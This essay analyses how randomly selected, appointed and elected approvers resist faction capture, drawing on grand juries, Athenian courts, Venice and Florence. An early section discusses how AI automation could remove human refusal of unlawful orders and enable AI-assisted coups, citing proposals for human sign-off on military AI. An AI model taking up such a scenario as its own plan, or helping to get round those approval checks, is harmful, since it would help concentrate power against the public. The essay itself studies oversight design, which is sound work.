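# Random selection, appointment and election: which makes officials with sign-off power hardest to capture

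## What a checkpoint is, and the ways a faction can take control of one

Many legal systems require particular people to approve certain acts of power before they can go ahead. A police officer who wants to search a house usually needs a judge's warrant. A US president who wants a new secretary of defense needs the Senate's approval. A federal prosecutor who wants to charge someone with a serious crime needs the votes of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence to bring the charge. The people who give these approvals are appointed, elected or chosen by lot. Choosing people for a public task by lot is called sortition. Its defenders say it keeps money and party out of public decisions, while its critics say it leaves amateurs under the influence of whoever briefs them. Both claims depend on what a determined group can do to a judge, a senator or a juror.

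The grand jury is a convenient example because its rules are short and public. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a grand jury's action before anyone has to answer for an "infamous" crime, which the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Model Grand Jury Charge* (2005) defines as one that can carry more than a year in prison. Under Rule 6 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023), a court summons 16 to 23 people, government lawyers present evidence to them, and the jurors then vote with no one else present. An indictment needs the agreement of at least 12 jurors, and without it the result is a no-bill, a refusal to indict.

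A checkpoint is a point where an act of power cannot lawfully go ahead until particular people approve it, and sign-off power is the authority to give or refuse that approval. A clerk who quietly loses a file can also stop a prosecution, but the clerk's desk is not a checkpoint because the law never required the clerk's consent. A faction is any group, inside or outside government, that tries to get its way at a checkpoint regardless of the rules, such as a drug ring that wants its leader left alone or a ruling party that wants a rival indicted on thin evidence. The ruling party may well have the prosecutor on its side, in which case the person explaining the evidence to the jurors works for the faction.

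Capture means a faction's lasting control over a checkpoint's decisions, gained by choosing, rewarding or informing the people who make them. Intimidation means changing a decision by threatening those people or their families. The political theorist Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, uses "capture" more widely, and interchangeably with "corruption", for the ways the wealthy and powerful bend public policy to their advantage. The narrower sense is useful here because capture and intimidation need different remedies. Giving officials no career to protect removes one of the main means of capture, but it does nothing for a juror whose children are threatened. A single bribe falls between the two, since it buys one vote but amounts to capture only if the faction can count on buying the next one.

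### Why the question has come up now

Checkpoints have never been the only obstacle to an abusive order, because the people who have to carry it out can refuse, stall or leak. The legal scholar O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that soldiers and civil servants check the US executive branch in this way because their interests differ from the president's, they have their own duty to the law, and they lack many of the president's legal protections. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks civil servants have had so much autonomy mainly because nobody can, in practice, direct millions of employees, as he writes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same discretion in police forces and armies, where whole organizations as well as individuals can decline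 an order.

All of them expect artificial intelligence to weaken it. If machines do the work, fewer people are in a position to say no, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes an end point where nobody remains to "refuse or slow-roll" an unlawful order. How close that is remains disputed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) tied the danger to systems far more capable than those of April 2025, while Rozenshtein, half a year later, thought that existing tools could do most of what he feared. Machines also don't have to be obedient. Forethought expects real pressure to build systems that follow the law, but fears that leaders will sometimes get obedient ones anyway.

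If informal refusal is fading, formal refusal matters more, so some people want the law to require human approval. Defense One (2026) reported on a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would require written approval from an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for "high consequence" military uses of AI. O'Keefe would have Congress vote on each AI deployment in the government functions most open to abuse. How well such a requirement works depends on who gives the approval, and an undersecretary owes the job to the same president whose plan needs the signature.

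### Three ways to fill the post, and who controls each

Under appointment, a few people choose the official. Sometimes a second body has to agree, as the Senate does for the most senior US officials, but this cannot extend far down the ranks because, as O'Keefe points out, a Senate that had to consent to every officer and employee would have little time for anything else. A faction that wants its own people at an appointed checkpoint has to win over only a handful of appointers, or none if it already holds the appointing office. Constitution-writers try to compensate by splitting the power to appoint, or by giving appointees long terms and protection from dismissal so that they can safely disappoint the person who chose them.

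In an election, voters choose from a ballot that other people have drawn up, after a campaign that other people have paid for. Bagg counts the influence of wealthy interests on elections among his reasons for seeking alternatives. Still, a faction has to sway a great many votes to win an election, and it has to do much of that in the open. Voters can also remove a bad choice at the next election, but an official who must win again risks losing office over an unpopular decision.

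When officials are selected by lot, nobody chooses the individuals. Bagg borrows the political theorist Peter Stone's argument that any procedure allowing good reasons to influence a choice also lets in bad ones, and only random selection excludes both. Random selection cannot favor competent or honest people, so it makes sense only where keeping bad reasons out matters more than letting good ones in. Bagg thinks this is true of overseeing officials but not of lawmaking.

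Random selection keeps people's own reasons out of the draw, but those reasons can still influence who is in the pool beforehand and who sits on the resulting panel. In a federal grand jury, for example, a judge can excuse any juror for good cause at any time and also appoints the foreperson, so an appointed official helps shape a randomly selected body. Most real posts combine selection methods in this way.

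The three methods also tend to go with different lengths of service. Appointed and elected officials usually hold their posts for years, as part of a career, while people picked by lot usually serve for a single task. The method doesn't dictate the term, though, since a government could appoint someone for a day or draw a name for life. Some of the resistance to capture that defenders credit to random selection may therefore come from the short term. A federal grand jury, which can sit for 18 months and sometimes longer, has less of that protection than a jury that meets for a week.

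### Seven points of attack

A faction can interfere with a checkpoint at seven points. It can influence who enters the pool and who is then drawn or chosen. It can approach people before they serve, pressure them while they serve, and reward or punish them afterwards. It can also control what they hear and which question they face, or ignore or bypass their decision.

Whoever makes the pool can strongly influence the result without tampering with the draw, because a fair draw from a packed list gives a packed panel. American law tries to guard against this in federal grand juries. *The Federal Grand Jury*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that courts must select jurors at random from a fair cross section of the community in the district or division where they sit, without discrimination by race, color, religion, sex, national origin or economic status. A defendant, a government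 attorney or a member of a wrongly excluded group can challenge the selection. But where a case could lawfully go to more than one district, choosing the district means choosing the pool. Appointment and election also have unwritten pools, made up of the people an appointer would consider or a party would nominate. Bagg argues that these people belong to a distinct political class with shared blind spots, which can favor wealthy interests even when no one intends it.

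The draw is the random step that picks people from the pool, and a faction that controls it needs no influence anywhere else. Bagg thinks cheating in a lottery is especially difficult because the process is so simple and open to view. That depends on people being able to see the draw, which is easier with numbered balls drawn in front of an audience than with a computer program. A faction has no need to cheat when an appointer or voters choose. A minister who picks a loyal friend for a vacant post has usually broken no rule, and a donor who pays for a friendly candidate's advertising may not have either.

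A faction can also approach people before they serve. Its chance of success depends on how long it knows their names before the vote. A sitting official's name is public for years, and a candidate seeks supporters and makes them promises before taking office. Random selection can cut that time to days or hours. If the panel is large and the draw is late, a faction has to buy the support of much of the pool in advance to be sure of the votes it needs.

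Once people are serving, a faction can bribe or threaten them directly. Bagg concedes that this includes randomly selected citizens, but calls cash and violence crude tools, which the authorities can police far more easily than a hint about a future job. Protections such as anonymity make bribes and threats cruder still. A grand jury also keeps each juror's vote secret. Only the jurors may be in the room while they deliberate and vote (with an interpreter if a juror has a hearing or speech impairment), and the record shows how many agreed to an indictment. A faction that has paid for a vote therefore has trouble checking that it got one. However, Rule 6 binds jurors, government lawyers and court reporters to secrecy but not witnesses, who see the jurors' faces when they testify.

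The prospect of a later reward works best on people who make a career of public office. Bagg lists freedom from it as one of three advantages of random selection. Career officials look ahead to the next post, or to a well-paid job in the industry they now regulate, and a faction can exploit that without making an offer that a court would call a bribe. A judge with life tenure has no reappointment to worry about but may still hope for promotion. A juror goes back to being a nurse or an electrician, so the faction has much less to offer. But jurors remain exposed to punishment, because once the panel dissolves they are private people again, without an office, colleagues or bodyguards, and anyone who has learned their names can find them.

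Random selection may help least when a faction controls what officials hear and which question they face. People new to a task rely on whoever explains it to them, and Bagg notes that even professional regulators drift toward an industry's view when the industry supplies their information. His answer is to ask citizens a narrow yes-or-no question and let openly partisan advocates argue both sides. A federal grand jury gets a narrow question but does not hear advocates for both sides, since government attorneys may attend its sessions and the defendant's lawyer is not on the list of people who may. A commentary in FedScoop observed that officials who supervise AI systems can satisfy a legal requirement for human involvement without having the information, time or institutional support to object. A second source of information is a partial remedy. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers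 push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require commanders, for the first five years, to verify any target that an AI system proposes by some means other than AI.

Finally, a faction can go around the holders. A prosecutor who fails with one grand jury can try another. Rule 6 doesn't forbid this, and it expressly allows government attorneys to pass grand jury material to a second federal panel. The prosecutor can also bring a lesser charge that carries no more than a year in prison and so needs no grand jury. At other checkpoints, an executive may declare an emergency, or act without approval and wait for someone to object. A refusal has force only if others honor it, and a grand jury's refusal depends on judges, who will not try a felony without an indictment or the defendant's waiver of one. How the holders are chosen makes little difference to any of this, except perhaps indirectly,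 since voters may resent the bypassing of an official they elected more than the bypassing of 23 strangers. The checkpoint's legal basis matters more, because an agency can rescind its own policy on human approval far more easily than it can get Congress to repeal a statute.

### Forcing an approval and blocking one

A rule that makes it harder for a faction to force an approval can make it easier for a faction to block one. Suppose a panel has *n* members and an approval takes *k* votes. A faction that can't rely on anyone else's support must control *k* members to force an approval and *n* − *k* + 1 members to block one. Each vote added to the requirement therefore means that forcing an approval takes one more member and blocking it takes one fewer. On a panel of 23 with a requirement of 12 votes, a faction needs 12 members to do either. If the requirement rises to 16, eight members can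 block an approval, and if the vote must be unanimous, one member can.

A federal grand jury needs 12 votes to indict however many jurors attend, so blocking an indictment takes 12 refusals when all 23 are present but only five when 16 are. A faction can also stop proceedings by frightening eight of the 23 into staying at home, because at least 16 must attend for the jury to do business. The court can replace jurors it has permanently excused with alternates, so absences tend to delay an indictment rather than prevent it, but a witness may disappear in the meantime.

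A faction's methods also depend, roughly, on whether it needs a yes or a no. Threats suit a faction that needs a no, since it may have to frighten only a few people, and a frightened person's easiest course is to do nothing. A faction that needs a yes has to get a dozen people to act together, so it will usually do better by shaping the pool or the evidence. If it can ask again after a refusal, though, it has a large advantage, because it needs to succeed only once.

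The same trade-off appears when designers add checkpoints instead of votes. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI systems might need approval from several senior officials, with judges possibly holding a veto. That makes a coup harder, but it also gives an enemy or a mutinous officer more places to stop a legitimate order. Bagg thinks the most serious objection to his own proposal for citizen oversight is that any additional body able to block decisions may protect the status quo, including the parts a faction already likes.

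## Athenian courts: jurors drawn on the morning of the trial

Besides trying lawsuits and crimes, the jury courts of Athens in the fourth century BC had the final say on whether a man passed the examination required to take up a public post. Officials leaving their posts had to submit accounts, and a jury heard any resulting charge of theft or bribe-taking. *The Athenian Constitution*, a survey of the city's government from around 330 BC by Aristotle or possibly one of his students, describes these procedures. Mirhady (2006), in *Aristotle and the Law Courts*, notes that the city's Council also lost the power to impose death sentences, which only a court could do from then on. Athenian juries, which were chosen by lot, therefore had sign-off power over some of the city's gravest decisions.

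Athenians elected their generals and other military officers by open vote instead of choosing them by lot, and let them serve as often as they could win election. This roughly fits Bagg's condition for random selection, since an army needs a skilled commander more than an impartial one.

Any male citizen over thirty could be a juror if he owed the state no money and had not lost his civil rights. The usual account is that the city drew up a list of 6,000 jurors every year. Mirhady is wary of this number, which comes from one passage in *The Athenian Constitution* and a line in Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*. He thinks it is more likely an approximate count of the men who regularly served than a limit. The historian Mogens Hansen, cited by Lanni, estimated that the courts needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each of 175 to 225 days a year. A list of 6,000 would have held three to four times as many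 jurors as the courts needed on one of those days.

### From the ticket to the verdict

Each juror owned a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme (home district) and one of ten letters, which divided his tribe into ten sections. On a court day he went to his tribe's entrance, one of ten, and dropped the ticket into the chest marked with his letter. An attendant shook the chests, and an archon (a senior official) drew a ticket from each. The man whose ticket was drawn had to hang up the others from that chest. Aristotle explains that this man was chosen by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might have tampered with the results.

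The tickets hung in columns on an allotment machine, the kleroterion. Later stone versions are slabs with rows of slots and a tube down which officials fed black and white dice. Each die decided whether a row of five men served (white) or went home (black). Papazarkadas, in *Courts, Magistrates and Allotment Procedures*, dates the surviving machines to the 160s BC, well over a century after Aristotle's description, so they are only an indirect guide to the equipment of his day.

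A man selected by a white die still didn't know which case he would hear. He drew a lettered counter from a vase, showed it to the archon, and went to the courtroom with that letter. Aristotle says this was done so that nobody could "collect the jurors of his choice into any particular court". An attendant handed each juror a staff in the color painted over his courtroom's door, so the staff would not match if he entered a different room. Since each man drew his own counter, five friends selected by the same white die would usually end up in different rooms.

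Once the courts were full, a further lottery assigned a magistrate to preside over each court, and another picked the jurors who would count the votes and run the water-clock that limited the speeches. A court heard one public case or several private ones in a day.

The panels were much larger than modern juries. Private claims of up to 1,000 drachmas went to 201 jurors and larger ones to 401. Most courts had 500 members, though historians usually write 501, and the most important public cases went to 1,000 or 1,500. Officials gave every juror two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. They handed these out in front of both parties so that nobody could receive two of a kind. The juror hid the stem with his hand and dropped the ballot that counted into a bronze urn and the other into a wooden one. A majority decided the case,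 and a tie went to the defendant.

These arrangements kept a briber from checking how the jurors he had paid voted. Frightening jurors into abstaining would not have worked well either, because a juror could collect his pay only with a token he received when he voted, and anyone who stayed at home missed the draw.

### How the procedure tightened

The full procedure took about a century to develop. The classicist Carawan (2015), in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, reconstructs the stages, largely from jokes in comedies. In the 420s jurors seem to have belonged to one court for an extended period. A litigant could therefore find out who his jurors would be long before his trial, and Carawan thinks this invited corruption.

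By about 390 the city assigned jurors to lettered sections in their home areas and then drew lots to match letters with courts. Some men got several tickets with different letters, which improved their chances of sitting at all, or of sitting on a case where somebody was offering bribes. The city then moved the lot-drawing machines to the agora, the public square, where each man had to take part in the draw with his own section. In a comic fragment from around 370, jurors go to their courts "one by one". The system Aristotle describes, with three or four successive lots, was in place by about 330.

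Each of these reforms shortened the time between when a litigant could identify his jurors and when they voted. Preventing bribery was probably not the only motive. Carawan argues that the lettered sections began as a way to balance the regions of Attica, and he considers the later layers of randomness redundant. He grants that symbolism also played a part.

Corruption also affected the pools the Athenians drew from. Demes used to fill some minor posts from their own members, but they sold the places, so the city moved the draw to the tribe, a much larger group. In the mid-fourth century it re-enrolled every citizen. According to Conover's *Rethinking Anti-Corruption Reforms* (2014), people feared that resident foreigners had got onto the citizen registers through corrupt trials. A foreigner wrongly registered as a citizen could have become a juror.

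### Anytus and the evidence of bribery

*Life Death and Litigation in the Athenian Agora* gives the traditional view that selection by lot, large panels and random assignment of cases "precluded bribery or corruption". Aristotle, however, writes that jury bribery began after Athens started paying its jurors. He names the first offender as Anytus, a commander who bought an acquittal when he was tried for losing the stronghold of Pylos.

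The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The trial took place in about 409 BC, some eighty years before Aristotle's account. Mirhady points out that it must have come at least forty years after jury pay began, which makes it hard to blame the bribery on pay. Aristotle tells the story just after reporting a complaint that pay had attracted the wrong sort of juror, so he may have heard it from people who already disliked popular courts. If Carawan's sequence is right, Anytus stood trial before the city introduced the fourth-century draws. His acquittal is at best evidence that someone could bribe a large jury when its members were easy to identify.

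The evidence for the later period is mostly suspicion. Conover, a classicist and lawyer, finds that Athenians kept voicing fears about corrupted courts and changing the procedure in response. He also thinks there is a persuasive case that political clubs could channel bribes, which makes sense, since a club already had the contacts that a lone litigant would have needed to build. He considers it impossible to measure how well the city's safeguards against bribery worked overall. I think the reforms show that Athenians took the danger seriously, but we can learn little from them about how often anyone managed to corrupt a court.

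The draw at least forced a litigant to bribe many more men than he needed. If all 6,000 men on the list turned up, each had one chance in twelve of joining a particular court of 500, so a litigant would have had to approach about 600 to get 50 bought jurors. Mirhady stresses the money wasted on the others. If the litigant promised to pay only those who ended up on his case, however, the main risk would have been that any of the 600 could report the offer. But Mirhady also says that a handful of bought votes could be enough in a close case.

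### Unpredictability and its limits

Modern defenders of sortition have turned this Athenian practice into a general argument. In *Sorting Out Sortition* (2009), the political theorist Dowlen holds that the most important feature of a lot is that it is "arational", meaning that it makes no use of reasons. He calls the draw a "blind break" between making up the pool and reaching the decision, two steps where people do use reasons. Democratic Audit's *Heads or Tails?* (2016) attributes to him the view that avoiding the divisions voting causes justifies accepting the occasional unworthy official.

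Peter Stone, whose argument about good and bad reasons Bagg borrows, defines a lottery in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) as a process whose outcome is unpredictable "given available information". *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013), a commentary critical of both men, says they share the view that sortition's main value is protecting politics from factions and corruption. They see a fairly modest role for it, arguing with Gil Delannoi in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution* that random selection contributes most when it picks impartial guardians of a democratic system. That is close to the job of giving or refusing approval.

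Jon Elster, another political theorist, makes a similar but more general argument in *Securities Against Misrule* (2013). He recommends that the designers of institutions try to reduce the influence of self-interest, passion, prejudice and bias on decision-makers, and then accept whatever they decide. Drawing lots suits that approach because it keeps a faction's interests out of the selection without requiring anyone to know the right verdict.

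Unpredictability protects a checkpoint because nobody can choose the members and nobody knows in time whom to approach. A lot drawn a year in advance provides only the first protection. In Athens, the Council of Five Hundred, whose members were chosen by lot for a year, used to judge the patterns for the robe that the city presented to Athena. People thought the Council showed favoritism, so the city gave the job to a court drawn by lot. Both bodies were large and randomly selected, which suggests that late selection and short service mattered. But the courts also voted by secret ballot, whereas the Council could vote by show of hands, so this one case can't show which difference mattered.

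Stone's phrase "given available information" also implies that the protection ends once people know who the jurors are. At dawn an Athenian jury was unpredictable, but by mid-morning anyone in the courtroom could see who was on it. Athens limited this risk by holding the vote within hours. A trial that lasts for weeks gives a faction time to find and threaten the jurors, and random selection no longer protects them. De Azevedo and Gölz, who write software for drawing citizens' assemblies, also value unpredictability as an obstacle to bribery in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), but assembly members may meet over many days after they are drawn.

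Drawing jurors by lot also doesn't protect against an interest that the whole pool shares. Athenian jurors drew their pay from the public purse, which received the property that courts confiscated, so any 500 jurors would have had the same temptation to confiscate. Aristotle recommended in his *Politics* that this property go to religious uses instead. Random selection doesn't stop a skilled speaker from swaying the jury either. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle worried that jurors decide on the spur of the moment and that anger or pity keeps them from seeing the truth.

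### The odds for a single panel

Suppose 30% of a large pool is loyal to a faction, each draw is independent, and everyone else votes against the faction. The chance that a panel of *n* people has exactly *j* loyal members is C(*n*, *j*) × 0.3ʲ × 0.7ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*. The faction's chance of forcing an approval, or of blocking one, is the sum of these probabilities over every *j* large enough to do so.

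| Panel and votes needed to approve | Chance of forcing an approval | Chance of blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 members, 7 votes | 3.9% | 11.8% |
| 12 members, 9 votes | 0.17% | 51% |
| 12 members, all 12 votes | about 5 in 10 million | 98.6% |
| 501 members, 251 votes | below 10⁻¹⁸ | below 10⁻¹⁸ |

A faction with 30% of the pool will get a majority on about one 12-person panel in 26. On a panel of 501, it can expect about 150 members, give or take 10, and needs 251, so its chance of a majority is less than one in a billion billion.

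Requiring unanimity makes a forced approval almost impossible, but it also gives the faction a veto on nearly every panel. That may be acceptable for a checkpoint that guards against wrongful prosecutions, but probably not for one that has to approve urgent or routine acts, since the faction could halt them. A large panel with a simple majority avoids this dilemma but requires summoning hundreds of people every time.

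These figures understate the risk because they assume that nobody outside the faction ever agrees with it, and real jurors listen to the case. If the other 70% of the pool is split, the faction needs only two in seven of them to reach half of the total. If 40% of them find its case convincing, 58% of the whole pool will vote its way, and it wins 61% of the time before a panel of 12 and more than 99.9% of the time before a panel of 501. Without its loyal members, if everybody in the pool had a 40% chance of agreeing, it would win before the large panel only a few times in a million. A large panel closely reflects the leanings of its pool, including the votes that someone has bought. This is Mirhady's point about close cases on a larger scale, and it is the main reason I would not treat the size of a panel as a substitute for protecting the pool.

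The odds in the table also apply to only one panel. A faction has a better chance if it can go to a new panel after each refusal, as American prosecutors often can with grand juries.

If a single appointer picks all 12 members of a panel, a faction that controls the appointer gets all 12, and it would get a panel of 501 just as easily. Suppose the faction has a 30% chance of controlling the appointer. It then averages 3.6 members on a panel of 12, the same as under the lot, but it has the whole panel 30% of the time and no one on it 70% of the time. A lot would give it the whole panel about 5 times in 10 million. The faction also keeps its control for as long as the appointer stays in office, while a lot starts again with every panel. Splitting the appointments among 12 people brings the odds back toward those of a lot, provided that the 12 are independent of one another and don't, for example,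 all owe their own posts to the same party.

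## Venice and Florence: lotteries against family factions

Venice and Florence each drew their rulers from a few hundred families. People in both cities feared that one family, with its relatives, clients and debtors, would take over the government permanently, and both cities used lots to prevent it. The Venetian lottery lasted as long as the republic. Florence's also survived for a long time, but after 1434 the Medici strongly influenced whose names were drawn.

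### Ten rounds to elect a doge

The doge was Venice's head of state and held office for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Great Council, an assembly of the city's noble men, elected him in ten rounds, five by lot and five by vote. Members under thirty took no part, and no two men from the same family could sit in the same group of electors.

The table follows *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007), which studies the election as if it were a computer security protocol.

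| Round | Who acts | Result | Approvals needed | Refusals that block a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lot | 30 members of the Great Council | – | – |
| 2 | lot | 9 of the 30 | – | – |
| 3 | the 9 vote | 40 electors | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | lot | 12 of the 40 | – | – |
| 5 | the 12 vote | 25 electors | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | lot | 9 of the 25 | – | – |
| 7 | the 9 vote | 45 electors | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | lot | 11 of the 45 | – | – |
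| 9 | the 11 vote | 41 electors | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | the 41 vote | the doge | 25 | 17 |

In each vote the electors approved or rejected the proposed names. A candidate needed a set number of approvals to join the next group, and the electors held another ballot if too few candidates passed.

There are reasons for some of these numbers. Every vote before the last required three quarters of the group, rounded up. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that four factions, each smaller than the largest faction, could not reach this threshold together if the largest refused. The final group had 41 members because an earlier group of 40 had tied in 1229. Officials probably drew 30 names and then 9 of those, rather than 9 directly, because 480 balls are hard to mix properly in one urn.

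*64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) found that requiring 25 votes out of 41 matches a modern formula for avoiding voting cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). Mowbray and Gollmann wonder whether the Venetians simply chose 25 so that the 24 families who claimed to have founded the city would fall one vote short.

### What the lots and the votes each did

The lots made it hard to know whom to bribe. A family that had won over one of the 40 men named in the third round had only a 30% chance of seeing him among the 12 who voted next. The chance was 36% for one of the 25 and 24% for one of the 45. The city also sequestered the voters. Voting let them consider whether a man was suitable and how many others would accept him, which a lot cannot do.

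One lot followed by one vote would have served both purposes, so the repetition needs another explanation. Mowbray and Gollmann looked for one using a model in which the council's 480 members belong to two loyal factions, each with its own candidate. A faction with enough seats to meet the requirement fills the next group with its own people. If neither has enough, they bargain and share the seats in proportion to their strength.

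Unless one faction is very small, the result then depends on how many of the first nine electors each side gets. A faction with two or fewer of the nine always loses, and one with seven or more always wins. With three, four, five or six, its chances of winning are about 20%, 39%, 61% and 80%. The table below combines these figures with the odds of drawing each number from a large council. For comparison, the middle column shows a simpler lottery in which one randomly drawn member picks the doge.

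| Faction's share of the council | Majority vote | One random member decides | Venetian procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 93% |

A faction with 60% of the council would win every majority vote and could keep the office indefinitely. Under the Venetian procedure it would lose one election in three, and it would need about 77% of the council for a 90% chance of winning. However, a faction with 30%, which could never win a majority vote, would sometimes win under the Venetian procedure. Mowbray and Gollmann conclude that the better procedure depends on whether the greater danger is an attacker who controls a few voters or one who controls most of them. The second danger matters more here because capture means lasting control.

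Most of the smaller faction's chance comes from bargaining. With 30% of the council, it would get seven of the first nine seats in fewer than one in 200 elections, but three to six seats in more than half. The estimates therefore depend on assuming that bargaining ends in a proportional split, and real Venetians may have struck quite different deals. Each extra pair of rounds improves the minority's chances by less than the last, and a twelfth round would have changed very little.

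Mowbray and Gollmann also asked which faction a selfish noble should join if the winning doge shared a fixed reward among his supporters. Under majority voting, his best choice is a faction with barely more than half the votes, because each extra member shrinks his share. Under the Venetian procedure, the best size is 357 out of 480, or about three quarters, so a candidate had a reason to build a broad coalition.

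Later work separates the effect of the lots from that of the high thresholds. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, reduces the procedure to two rounds, in which a lot picks *c* delegates from the council and a candidate needs *t* of their votes. If *pₓ* is the chance that the smaller faction gets exactly *x* delegates, its chance of winning is

*w* = Σ *pₓ* · (*x*/*c*) for *x* from *c* − *t* + 1 to *t* − 1, plus Σ *pₓ* for *x* from *t* to *c*.

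The first sum covers the cases in which neither side has *t* votes and the two must bargain. Molinari assumes that each side's chance of prevailing then equals its share of the delegates. The second sum covers the cases in which the smaller faction has enough votes by itself. Molinari proves that *w* never exceeds the faction's share of the whole council, and that it rises toward that share as *t* rises. So in this model the majority gives up some power, but it never does worse than it would if one random member decided.

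If the whole council votes, without a lot, and a candidate needs four fifths of it, a faction with 19% has no influence and one with 21% can block everybody. A briber then needs to buy only the few votes that carry a faction past 20%. With a lot, each extra supporter raises the faction's odds only slightly, which Molinari thinks may have weakened the incentive to bribe. The model has only two factions, though, and Venice often had more.

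Mowbray and Gollmann get almost identical probabilities from a seven-round version with groups that alternate between 9 and 45, so none of this required ten rounds. They suspect that the complexity was "security theatre", a long public ritual in which the nobles showed one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result.

### What the procedure did not stop

Lots and thresholds did not prevent tactical voting. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an underdog, went from 17 approvals among the 41 electors in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth. According to one story, his supporters had been voting for a candidate nobody wanted so that others would accept Foscari as an alternative, and then suddenly switched to him. Seventeen votes were also just enough to block everyone else. Foscari stayed in office for 34 years, longer than any other doge. The electors probably still voted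 on candidates one after another in 1423. Later electors voted on all the candidates at once, which leaves less room for this trick.

The person who drew the lots was another weak point. Until 1328 he was a nobleman appointed for the task. After that a boy did it. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council went to pray at St Mark's and took the first boy he saw afterwards. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right place at the right time, although they cite no case of this.

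The lots also drew only from the nobility. In 1297 the council closed its list of about 200 member families, and it rarely admitted new ones afterwards. Of the 75 doges elected under the ten-round procedure, 70 came from families that already had a seat in 1297. They shared only 44 surnames, and more than a third of them came from 13 of the founding families. The procedure could stop one noble family from shutting out the others, but every elector was a nobleman who shared the interests of the nobility.

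Mowbray and Gollmann also give the procedure only limited credit for keeping the office from becoming hereditary. After 1268, a doge came from his predecessor's family only twice, and both times they were brothers. Among the 43 earlier doges this happened seven times, and in six of those cases a son followed his father. However, the Venetians had ended the main cause in the mid-eleventh century, when they stopped letting a doge name a co-ruler who then succeeded him. No doge came from his predecessor's family between that change and 1268, so the lots at most helped to preserve an earlier reform.

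### Florence: names in a bag

Florence chose its rulers by lot, whereas Venice used lots to choose electors. Florence's main governing body, the Signoria, had a standard-bearer of justice and, after 1343, eight priors. It initiated all legislation and discussed it with two advisory councils of 12 and 16 men. The Signoria served for two months, the council of 12 for three and the council of 16 for four. These terms left 150 places to fill every year, according to the provisional paper *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago et al., 2022).

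Florence's lottery dates from 1328. Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview*, which accompanies a database of Florentine office-holders, describes the decades before it. At first the outgoing priors generally chose their successors after consulting guild leaders and other advisers. In 1301 the head of one faction attacked the government palace and forced the election of a Signoria made up entirely of his own side, and the poet Dante, a former prior, went into exile soon afterwards. In 1304, and again between 1313 and 1316, the group in power responded to further strife by nearly doubling the number of priors. Belloc and colleagues see the lottery as an answer to this kind of conflict, meant to let a fairly large number of citizens into government while preventing any family from dominating it for too long.

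The process began with a scrutiny, in which a special commission voted on which guild members were fit for office. Slips with the approved names went into bags, and officials locked the bags in a chest in the sacristy of the church of Santa Croce. Shortly before each new term, they carried the chest to the government palace and opened it in front of the Signoria and its councils. A notary then drew slips until he had filled every place.

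Many of the men whose names the notary drew did not serve. He passed over anyone who had held office too recently, had a close relative in office, owed taxes, was away from the city, was too young or had died. The Florentines said a man whose name came out had been "seen", and one who took up the post had been "seated". After the Black Death of 1348, the city had to open the bags and read out the names to learn who was still alive.

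Two-month terms and the bans on relatives and recent holders kept a family from simply occupying the Signoria. The notary also drew from the oldest bags first, which slowed any faction that gained control of a scrutiny, because its opponents kept the approvals they had won in earlier ones.

The lottery's weak point was the pool of names, which a commission chose and which could stay in use for years. A scrutiny was supposed to take place about every five years, but a group in power could delay it for as long as the existing bags suited them. From the 1340s, officials called accoppiatori sometimes selected in advance the names that would go into a draw. Six of the eight priors in each Signoria came from the greater guilds, and from about 1387 about three of those six were drawn from a separate small bag, the borsellino, which contained men whom the government trusted. The registers show that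 the notary needed fewer slips from the small bag to fill each place, which confirms that somebody had sifted these names.

An oligarchy thus held power in Florence despite the lottery well before the Medici. The chronicler Giovanni Cavalcanti, recalling the 1420s, wrote that friends had told him the city was ruled more at dinners than in the palace, and that "many were elected to office but few to the government". Witt (1976), in *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407*, reports that most modern historians accept this as a fair description of the whole period from 1382 to 1434.

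### How the Medici kept the form

Wars in Lombardy drained Florence's treasury in the 1420s, and the city turned to its rich citizens for loans. The Medici network supplied about half of them between 1427 and 1432, according to *The Medici's Quiet Coup* (Belloc, Galbiati and Drago, 2024). A new assessment of every household's wealth also brought in taxpayers who wanted a share of the offices, and Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family's bank, won the support of many of them. In September 1433 the Signoria banished him on the charge of trying to manipulate the selection of office-holders.

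Cosimo's return took less than a month. The Signoria that took office on 1 September 1434 summoned an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission with wide powers. On 29 September the commission recalled him. It then exiled his chief opponent, Rinaldo degli Albizzi, and some of Rinaldo's followers. Afterwards the city held a new scrutiny and made up new bags of names.

The priors who started this had apparently been drawn from the bags in the usual way, so in 1434 the lottery could still harm the people in power. The register of draws is missing the names for the next election, in October, and for October 1433, just after Cosimo's banishment. Brown University Library suggests that officials may have filled the places "a mano" (by hand), in effect by appointment. If so, both sides bypassed the lottery when they most needed a particular result.

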